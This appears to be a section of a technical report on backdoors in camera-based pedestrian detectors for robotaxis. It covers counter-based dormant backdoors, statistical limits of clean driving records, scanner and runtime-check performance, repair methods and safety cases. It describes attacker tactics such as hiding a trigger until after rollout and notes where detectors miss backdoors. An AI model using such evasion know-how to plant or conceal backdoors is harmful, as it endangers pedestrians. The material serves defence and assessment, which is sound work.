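Some driving models have a short memory. *BadDreamer*'s world model takes four recent frames, so a backdoor in it could respond to a sequence of events within those frames but not to anything earlier. Other video models carry information forward from frame to frame for longer. A count that lasts for months would still have to persist through every restart of the car. Ding and colleagues say their attack requires a lasting count, but the counter in their prototype resets by default when the software reloads the model. In a car that reloads its models at every start, such a counter could delay the failure only within a single drive.

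However, a robotaxi's detector running at 10 frames a second processes 288,000 frames in a single eight-hour shift. A test programme that restarts the software before each short scenario would never get near a high limit, so some tests should run for as long as the car will.

The attacker also has to decide what to count. If a person with an umbrella stays in view for five seconds at ten frames per second, a detector that counts frames would add 50. It would reach a limit of 500 after ten such people, perhaps on the first wet morning. Counting people instead requires recognising that all 50 frames show the same person. The tracker already does this, so such a count is more likely to be in the tracker, or in software that reads its output, than in the detector.

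### Inspecting stored state and the computation graph

Unlike an ordinary backdoor, a backdoor that counts must store the count somewhere, and an inspector can look for that storage without knowing the trigger.

One approach is to list every value that persists between frames or between trips, along with which software writes it and which software reads it. Many of these values are legitimate. For example, a tracker may count the frames since it last detected an object, but it deletes that count when it stops tracking the object. A number that only rises, survives a restart and has no documented purpose would need an explanation.

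Engineers can also run the same recorded frames through a freshly started detector and one that has been running for weeks. If the detector has no memory, the outputs should match apart from tiny numerical differences. A larger mismatch would reveal hidden state, although the cause might be an ordinary bug. A match is weaker evidence, because the recording might not contain the backdoor's trigger.

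A more direct check is to inspect the computation graph, which lists a model's operations and the connections that carry data between them. In a detector that handles each frame separately, data flow from the image to the boxes and nothing carries over to the next frame. A counter would need storage that the model can write to, an operation that increases the stored value, a comparison with the limit, and a path from that comparison to the output. Detectors already contain comparisons, such as the confidence cutoff, so an inspector should look for one that depends on a stored value.

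Ding and colleagues say that automated analysis would struggle to find their added logic but that careful manual inspection might expose it. They suggest comparing a model's structure with a clean baseline, which should be practical when the detector follows a published design. This comparison is harder once the model has been converted for the car's chips, because conversion software merges and rearranges operations. The carmaker could inspect the model's structure before conversion and then convert that same version in-house.

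Inspecting the graph would not reveal the dormant backdoors in DeferBad and *Silent Until Sparse*, because the attacker changes only the values of the weights. A backdoored ResNet18 therefore has the same graph as a clean one. Inspecting the graph would also miss a count kept in the surrounding software, so reviewers have to read that code itself. There are good reasons for a car to record its mileage and number of starts, but those values should not affect whether a pedestrian appears in the object list.

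## What a clean driving record can show

A robotaxi company could respond to worries about hidden backdoors by arguing that its cars have already driven hundreds of millions of miles and would have shown any serious fault by now. Waymo's fleet is the best test of this argument because the company publishes both its driverless mileage and its crashes.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

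| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, and human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. A standard 95% interval for a count of seven runs from about 3 to 14, and even 14 is far below 93. The human figure includes a correction for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without the correction, it would be about 63, still nine times Waymo's.

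The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, did its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of rates, and its results broadly agree with Waymo's.

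This is strong evidence about ordinary driving on city streets, but weaker evidence about any one version of the software, because Waymo pools miles from all its releases. The company also says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and it leaves freeways out of the comparison.

### From clean miles to a failure rate

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

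(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than three per 100 million miles. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The classic use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They started from the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

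Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, and Waymo's total is now close to the required 275 million miles. But that requirement assumes no deaths. *Data* (2026), a news article on Waymo's safety figures, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died after another car hit them. Waymo's car may not have been to blame, but the human death rate also counts deaths regardless of blame. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

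Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. RAND calculated that 161 million miles are enough to show a 20% improvement on the human injury rate. Waymo has driven more than that, and its improvement is much larger than 20%.

### What Bayesian methods add

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before it starts driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a Bayesian method that uses such knowledge cautiously. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car already meets a strict target failure rate ε. Many sets of prior beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim under test.

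If the claim is that the failure rate is below p, the worst case turns out to have just two possibilities. Either the car exactly meets its target, or its failure rate is just above p. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of the claim are about

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% confident, or to have odds of 19 to 1, that a self-driving car is as safe as human drivers. The number of miles the car must drive without a death depends on how confident the assessor already is that it meets a stricter target, a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

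The same clean record justifies more confidence in a car that already had good evidence of safety. Ordinary test scores can't provide evidence that a car has no backdoor, because a backdoored model scores about the same as one without a backdoor. The 2020 study suggests basing some of the initial confidence on simple safety systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify with conventional methods. An independent emergency brake might be one such system.

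The researchers also worked out what happens after an update. Say the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed because the assessor began with a stronger belief about the old version, with 90% confidence that it met a very strict target. The assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse.

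A clean driving record also counts for less when the car's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor in the example is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, but 1,000 clean winter scenarios are still worth only about 120 clean summer ones.

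These results are a reason not to add up miles from different software releases as if they all came from one car. This matters more for backdoors, because someone who tampers with an update makes it worse than the old version, and engineers who believe it is "no worse" cannot tell otherwise from the old version's record.

### When the trigger does not arrive by chance

All these calculations need future driving to resemble past driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario as

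∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here I(x) is 1 if the car fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) describes how often that scenario occurs on the road. A backdoor adds a small group of scenarios in which I(x) is 1. Driving can reveal these failures only as often as those scenarios occur.

If a trigger occurs by chance once per billion miles on average, the probability of encountering it at least once in 100 million test miles is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the probability would be about 24%, and reaching 95% would take about 3 billion miles.

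A car may encounter the trigger without anyone noticing. If only one appearance of the trigger in ten involves a pedestrian in the car's path, the chance of a visible failure in 100 million miles falls to about 1%. Even a visible failure might not stand out in the crash statistics. An eighth pedestrian injury in Waymo's record, against 93 expected from human drivers, would hardly change the comparison. Investigating that crash would be more likely to reveal the cause.

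If the attacker keeps the trigger off the roads until after release, the fleet has no chance of encountering it during testing, however many miles it drives. The attacker can then put the trigger beside a busy crossing. I(x) stays the same because the model hasn't changed, but Op(x) rises sharply for scenarios that contain the trigger. The 3/n bound applies only to the old mix of scenarios. It also fails for a backdoor that counts exposures, since each clean mile may bring the failure closer.

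The rarity of a backdoor failure in past driving is a poor guide to how urgently the backdoor needs fixing, because an attacker who knows the trigger can cause the failure deliberately. With ordinary software faults, engineers can reasonably give priority to those that show up often, since fixing a very rare one does little for safety. The 2025 study cites research on large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

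### One model in thousands of cars

In a common-cause failure, several units fail for the same reason. Human drivers make many of their mistakes independently, but robotaxis that run the same model share its faults.

Waymo's good record on surface streets, for example, gave little warning of its recent trouble on freeways, which involved no attack. In November 2026, California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them drove into the same closed construction zone, as wallstreet-online's *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (2026) reports. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every city. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a later recall, apparently of all 4,488 cars. It lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

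A larger fleet collects evidence faster, but it also encounters rare triggers more often. A private car driven 12,000 miles a year would encounter a trigger that appears once every billion miles about once in 83,000 years. According to The Korea Herald, the International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the US in 2025 and forecasts between 700,000 and 3 million by 2035. If 700,000 cars with the same backdoor each drove 50,000 miles a year, together they would encounter that trigger about 35 times a year.

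Shared faults also make a clean record less informative than its mileage suggests. One fleet might average ten unrelated crashes a year, while in another a shared fault causes 1,000 crashes at once about every 100 years. Both average ten crashes a year, but the first fleet has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a year without a crash, and the second has a 99% chance. After one clean year, an assessor could be fairly sure that the first fleet had improved but would have learned almost nothing about the second. The n in the 3/n rule must count independent chances for the fault to appear, and for some shared faults that count is much closer to the number of years than to the number of miles.

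Releasing a new model in stages can limit the damage. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. Regulators initially need evidence only that a small number of aircraft will fly safely for, say, the first six months, rather than evidence that the new type will be safe for its whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, that record helps justify flying a larger fleet for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites later work that applies the same idea to self-driving cars.

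If the trigger occurs by accident, a small first stage in the rollout limits how many cars can fail before engineers learn of the problem. An attacker, however, can wait until the rollout is complete. Keeping some cars on an older release would help more against an attacker, provided that release doesn't contain the same backdoor.

One advantage of a shared model is that a company can correct every car with one software update, though this is not always quick. AutoSpies also describes a crash on 8 May 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer and then moved forward into another vehicle. Waymo began sending out the fix in mid-September. If a company suspected a backdoor, it would need to be able to stop the cars before finding the cause. Continuous monitoring, which regulators are starting to require, could help it act sooner.

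### What the record still rules out

A good driving record is still some evidence against backdoors. If a common object such as an umbrella had made Waymo's cars fail to detect pedestrians throughout those 271.3 million miles, there would almost certainly have been many more than seven pedestrian injuries.

The record also gives an upper bound on how often rarer accidental triggers injure pedestrians. If none of the seven crashes came from a trigger, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one trigger-caused pedestrian injury per 90 million miles. Even if all seven did, the 95% upper bound would be about one per 21 million miles. Both figures are averages over every release. A new release with 20 million miles and no pedestrian injuries would have a weaker bound of about one per 7 million miles.

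These bounds would be more useful if they were based on missed pedestrians instead of injuries. A backdoor might make the camera model miss many people who were never in danger, so a log of every pedestrian the lidar detected but the camera model missed could reveal a pattern long before a crash. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log doesn't separate false alarms from missed hazards, even a cautious analysis can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also note that successive decisions by a car's software are often related, so the assumption of independent trials is at best approximate.

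Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A backdoor would have to injure a great many people to cancel that benefit, so the mere possibility of one is not a good reason to take the cars off the road. But the benefit doesn't show that an attack is unlikely, and checking for one costs little compared with running a fleet.

### Simulation and deliberate trigger tests

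Simulation can test driving software on events too rare to study on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, since the fleet still hasn't driven enough miles to measure its death rate directly.

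If a simulator's library doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, simulating more miles won't reveal the backdoor. This is true even at the scale of Waymo, which had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. Testers have to add unusual objects to the library on purpose.

Testing possible triggers in simulation is much more manageable than waiting for a car to meet them on the road. Suppose a team lists 1,000 objects that might be triggers and simulates each one on or near a pedestrian in five different scenes, for 5,000 scenes in total. If a backdoor responds to one of those objects 60% of the time, roughly the lower end of the *BadDet+* results with physical road signs, the car has a 99% chance of missing the pedestrian in at least one of that object's five scenes. On the road, a car would have to drive 3 billion miles for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger that appears once in a billion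 miles. The team should also run every scene without the object, for comparison.

A clean result covers only the objects on the list and the version of the model tested. Its reliability also depends on how realistic the simulator is, since a backdoor that responds to a real object may not respond to a computer-generated copy. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found no rigorous way to convert a simulator's realism into a measurable level of risk. Tests on a closed track with real objects and the car's own cameras avoid this problem but take far longer, so a team might save them for the objects it considers the most likely triggers or those that gave odd results in simulation.

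## Searching a detector for a backdoor

Suppose an assessor receives a pedestrian detector from a supplier and must decide whether it contains a backdoor, without knowing the trigger. The methods they can use depend mostly on what the supplier provides.

| Method | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Finding outliers in the training data | The training images and labels, and usually a model trained on them |
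| Reconstructing a possible trigger | The weights and a few clean images |
| Examining weights or internal activations | The weights or the model's intermediate outputs, and sometimes many other models for comparison |
| Checking inputs while the car drives | Only the ability to query the model, for some methods |
| Repairing the model | The weights and trusted clean data |

The assessor should run backdoor scans on the file the car will run, because some backdoors don't show up in a scan until the model is later changed. A SuperNet needs a scan for each configuration.

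### Outliers in the training data

An assessor who has the training set can look for the poisoned examples in it. The usual approach is to run the training images through the trained model, record its activations (the values its internal layers produce) and group them by label. In *BadNets*, for example, most images labelled "speed limit" would produce similar activations, but the relabelled stop signs would probably form a small separate cluster, because the model reached the same label from different features. The assessor can inspect that cluster, remove it and retrain the model.

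This works less well for an attack that makes a detector miss pedestrians. The poisoned pedestrians have no box, so they are grouped with unlabelled background such as walls and trees. It may be simpler to run a detector from another source over the training images and list the people it finds who aren't labelled. Annotators miss people by accident, so the list could be long. But if many of the unlabelled people carry the same object, that object may be the trigger.

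Often there is no training set to search. TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, concentrated on finished models for this reason, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The programme began in 2020, and IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran it as a series of contests in which teams had to pick out the backdoored models from a mixed set.

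### Reconstructing a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach that did best in many of those contests, trigger inversion. The scanner takes some clean images and looks for a patch that makes a classifier give the same label to all of them. It describes the patch with a pattern δ and a mask m, and stamps it on an image x:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ.

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern δ replaces it. The scanner adjusts m and δ to make the chosen label more likely while keeping the mask small, then repeats the search for every other label.

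A large enough patch can push almost any classifier to any label, so finding one is little evidence of a backdoor. But a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's label, so that label should need a much smaller patch than the others. *Neural Cleanse* flags a label if its patch is far smaller than the median across all labels.

The method depends on a guess about the trigger's form. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows how a search that works for one kind of attack can fail for another. Assuming a small patch is more reasonable for a car than for a photo-sorting service, because an attacker has to put the trigger on a street, but the assumption still suits a trigger like a sticker better than one like an umbrella.

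### Why detectors are harder to scan

A classifier gives one answer per image. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that SSD, a common one-pass detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes, of which about eight remain after the software removes weak and duplicate ones. A scanner has to guess which objects the trigger affects, what they turn into, where the trigger sits and which boxes to watch. With 80 classes, a classifier has 80 possible target labels, but a detector that turns one class into another has 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible pairs, even before the scanner considers position and size. Scanners adapted from those built for classifiers took an average of 50 hours to check one detector, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes.

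If the backdoor makes the detector miss a pedestrian, there is no wrong label to search for. Cheng and colleagues instead examine the candidate boxes before the software discards any. The missed pedestrian's box is still among them, classed as background, so the scanner can treat "background" as one more target label.

A trigger affects some of a detector's boxes strongly and others hardly at all, so an average over all of them can hide the effect. Earlier scanners assumed that a trigger affects every example equally. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a bell-shaped curve to give more weight to the boxes that respond most.

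ODSCAN, from the same research group, narrows the search in stages. It needs the model's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class.

1. It uses the clean images to choose the few pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack.
2. It optimises a patch placed on or near the victim object, at first watching all the boxes and then only those that respond.
3. It checks how often the finished patch works and how confident the model is in the resulting wrong answers.

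The last step matters because detectors without backdoors also have weak spots. According to Reese and colleagues, an optimised patch can fool a clean detector more than 50% of the time, while ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time. The success rate alone can't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weak spot, so ODSCAN also uses confidence.

### How well the scanners did

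TrojAI held two rounds for object detectors and ranked the entries by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scanner gets 1.

| Scanner | Round 10 (2022) | Round 13 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Next-best trigger inversion | – | 0.763 |
| Best weight analysis | – | 0.694 |

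Cheng and colleagues consider round 13 the harder test because it had more types of detector and more datasets. A scan in that round took about seven minutes. Across 594 models from the two rounds, ODSCAN's average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification.

A scanner with an AUC of 0.926 may still miss many backdoors when its false-alarm rate is kept low. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed bell curves of equal width, the scanner would find about 66% of the backdoors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 39% at a rate of 1%. The real scores may be distributed differently, but an assessor should ask for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate rather than accept an AUC.

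A scanner's contest score may also not predict how well it works on a new model. Reese and colleagues reran entries from three image-classification rounds on the models from the other rounds, and many that had done well in their own round did poorly. The same could happen with an unfamiliar detector, so the scanner needs a new trial on clean and deliberately backdoored copies of that type of detector.

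### Looking inside the model

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without searching for a trigger. The assessor collects many models, some with backdoors and some without, and trains a classifier to tell them apart using statistics of their weights. This is fast, but in round 13 the teams had only 185 example models, each with tens of millions of weights. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors are harder to detect this way when a large network has a simple task, because its spare capacity can conceal them. A large detector trained on only a few road-user classes might fit that description.

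Other methods compare parts of the model with each other. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) checks for disagreement between the two stages of a detector such as Faster R-CNN, so its method can't be used on a one-stage detector.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer scanner, DistScan, which counts how often each class appears among a detector's candidate boxes. In a clean detector, the class proportions roughly match those in the training data. If 30% of the labelled objects were people, about 30% of the candidates should be people. A backdoor disturbs these proportions, even on images without the trigger. DistScan measures the gap between the two sets of proportions with a standard statistic, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and flags the model if the gap is too large. It needs a few hundred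 clean images or crops, the candidate boxes and the class counts of the training data, but not the model's weights.

The researchers tested it on attacks that affect the whole scene. For each combination of detector and dataset, they used 18 clean models and 18 with each kind of backdoor. The table gives the results for the attack that makes every object disappear.

| Detector and images | DistScan, backdoors found | DistScan, false alarms | Stage comparison, backdoors found | ODSCAN, backdoors found |
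|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, PASCAL VOC | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | – | 0 of 18 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 18 of 18 | 1 of 18 | – | 0 of 18 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

Across all three kinds of attack, DistScan found 204 of 216 backdoored models and ODSCAN found none. This is consistent with ODSCAN's good results on TrojAI, because ODSCAN was designed to find a local trigger that changes one class into another, and these attacks don't use one.

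DistScan's figures need some caution because the researchers set each threshold where it gave the best accuracy on the same models they were testing. Finding no false alarms among 18 clean models is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%. Accuracy depends heavily on the settings, too. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the cutoff for counting a candidate box from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered average accuracy from 95% to 68%.

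The backdoors were also drastic, because Wang and colleagues kept only models whose mean average precision fell below 5% when the trigger was present. A backdoor that hides only the person carrying the trigger might disturb the proportions less. When Wang and colleagues added more detectors and the narrower attacks from Chan and colleagues, DistScan's mean AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the stage comparison and 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan can't work on a detector whose only class is "pedestrian", because the proportion for that class is always 100%.

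### Checking inputs while the car drives

A runtime check tests each incoming image instead of the model, so it doesn't have to find the trigger before it appears. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes such a check for classifiers. It blends the incoming image with a series of other images and records the classifier's prediction for each blend. The predictions normally vary, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. STRIP measures the variation by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and treats unusually low entropy as a warning.

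If a backdoor makes a pedestrian vanish from a detector's output, there is no label to check for constancy. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents TRACE, a method designed for detectors that uses two tests. To find false objects, TRACE blends the image with different backgrounds and looks for an object in which the detector's confidence barely changes. To find hidden objects, it pastes an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at many positions in the image. The detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply near a trigger that hides things, and if the sign covers the trigger, the missing objects may reappear.

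The table shows the AUC for telling triggered COCO images from clean ones under Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack. Detector Cleanse is an earlier adaptation of STRIP to detectors.

| Runtime check | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.503 | 0.536 | 0.546 |
| Detector Cleanse | 0.692 | 0.679 | 0.606 |
| TRACE | 0.880 | 0.857 | 0.856 |

STRIP does little better than guessing here. TRACE does much better, though its AUC falls to between 0.75 and 0.82 when the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as the person under an umbrella.

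False alarms are a bigger problem on the road than in a laboratory. A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a check that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a check with an AUC of 0.88 would catch only about a quarter of triggered frames at that false-alarm rate. TRACE also runs the detector about 80 times per image with its recommended settings, or 800 times a second for one camera. TRACE seems better suited to recorded footage, such as every scene in which the lidar detected a pedestrian and the camera model didn't.

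### What a positive scan means

Scanner tests usually contain about as many backdoored models as clean ones. Backdoors are almost certainly rarer among models delivered in practice, so a positive result there is more likely to be a false alarm than it is in the tests.

A scanner that finds 94% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean detectors would roughly match DistScan's better results. If one delivered detector in 1,000 has a backdoor, then among 100,000 detectors the scanner would flag 94 of the 100 with backdoors and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 94 of the 5,089 flagged detectors, or 1.8%, would have a backdoor.

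| Share of models with a backdoor | Flagged models that have one, 5% false alarms | Flagged models that have one, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Nobody knows the true share, so these rows are only illustrations. A positive scan still raises the odds of a backdoor almost 19-fold in the 5% column, which is ample reason to investigate but not enough to accuse a supplier. In the 1-in-1,000 case, a negative scan lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 16,000 if the scanner can find that kind of backdoor. If it can't, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000.

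A second scanner helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it also had the same error rates, two positive scans would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1.8% to 26%. Trigger inversion also gives the assessor a candidate trigger to print out and test on new scenes, which is more useful than a score. If the detector reliably misses pedestrians beside the printed trigger, it is unsafe whether or not anyone planted the fault.

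### Backdoors that nobody planted

Such faults appear to be common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 models downloaded from the internet, mostly image and text classifiers, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A natural backdoor is a fixed change to the input that reliably causes a particular wrong answer, even though nobody poisoned the training data. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering about 1% of the image caused the same wrong label on 94% of the validation images.

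Tao and colleagues trace these faults mainly to the composition of the training data. A model that sees cows only on grass may learn to use the grass to identify them. Further training against the faults removed the ones they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

TrojAI's evaluators reached a milder conclusion. They optimised patches against traffic-sign classifiers from one round and excluded those that reproduced a planted trigger. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The two findings are compatible because the evaluators looked only for patches resembling the round's planted triggers, while Tao and colleagues looked for many other forms. Neither study shows how often a normally trained detector fails to detect pedestrians in this way.

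A scanner that flags a clean model may have found a natural backdoor, a patch that fools the model even though nobody planted it. In a contest this counts as a false alarm, but it may be useful to the assessor. In several TrojAI rounds, the clean models that scanners flagged most often had gone through stronger adversarial training, which developers use to make models harder to fool. Scanners could therefore be more likely to flag a careful supplier's model than a careless one's.

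### Repairing the model

An assessor who suspects a backdoor can reject the detector or try to repair it. One repair method, pruning, assumes that some neurons serve mainly the backdoor. The engineer runs clean images through the model, removes neurons that stay almost inactive, and usually fine-tunes the rest to recover accuracy. Another method, selective amnesia, retrains the model on randomly labelled images until it can no longer do its task and the backdoor no longer works, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

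TrojAI scored repairs of backdoored models with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

A repair scores well only if it removes most of the backdoor and keeps most of the accuracy. For clean models, the score counts only the accuracy kept. The programme's tests on street-sign classifiers included these methods:

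| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The simple pruning method did the most harm to clean models, which is a serious drawback if most flagged models are clean. The best method uses a separate network to correct the classifier's activations as it runs. But that network was trained on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and given 300 reference images. A car company would have to build a comparable collection of detectors before using this method.

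Dunnett and colleagues identify only one repair method designed for detectors, from *Towards Robust Object Detection*, and it is limited to two-stage models. They consider existing pruning methods hard to transfer to detectors, especially transformer-based ones. Ordinary fine-tuning is easy to apply, but Chan and colleagues' disappearance backdoor largely survived it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. Retraining from data of known provenance is probably safer if the supplier can do it.

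### The limits of detection

Even better scanners may never find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are undetectable.

Their first result concerns a tester who can only query the model. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, so the tester would have to forge one to find such an input by querying. This is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The result holds for any classifier, but a tester who can inspect the model's inner workings might notice the part that checks signatures.

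The second result removes even that possibility for certain simple models, including one type that learns from randomly chosen features. The attacker tampers only with the random choices made in training. Even with the full weights and the training data, a tester can't distinguish the backdoored model from one trained without tampering in any feasible time, if a particular mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

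The two proofs rule out a general scanner whose clean result guarantees that a model has no backdoor. They do not show that the backdoors in the pedestrian experiments are undetectable, and scanners do find many similar ones. The second proof does not cover modern object detectors. The triggers in both proofs are precise numerical changes to the input, which a camera is unlikely to reproduce from an object on a wet street.

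Removal may be possible even where detection isn't. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that never ask whether a backdoor exists. Suppose that the correct answers follow a linear function f with no constant term. Then for any random input r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The user gives the model x + r and r instead of x, which may contain a trigger, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is drawn from a wide enough range, both inputs look random, so a trigger in x has almost no effect on what the model receives. If the model is wrong on 1% of such inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of r and taking the most common result makes errors even rarer.

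The guarantee holds even if whoever trained the model was dishonest, but it requires the correct answers to have a certain mathematical structure. The paper proves versions for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and for another class with a simple mathematical description. Pedestrian detection has no known structure of this kind. Subtracting the detector's output on random pixel values from its output on a street scene with those values added would not recover the boxes for the original scene.

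## A safety case for a pedestrian detector

No scanner can guarantee that a detector has no backdoor, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence. Safety engineers usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They split a broad claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians", into narrower ones and support each with a test result, a review or a design document.

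Two public examples of safety cases cover vision models in cars. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the vision component of SMIRK, a Swedish research system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), from the British Standards Institution, works through part of a safety case for a stop-sign detector. Neither covers attacks, but both show where evidence about a backdoor would fit.

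### How the standards divide the problem

| Standard | Subject | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults, such as a failed chip or a software bug | Outside its subject |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of a system that works as designed | Excludes attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in vehicles | Absent from its scope statement and table of contents |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of vehicles | Covered if the company's own analysis lists it as a threat |
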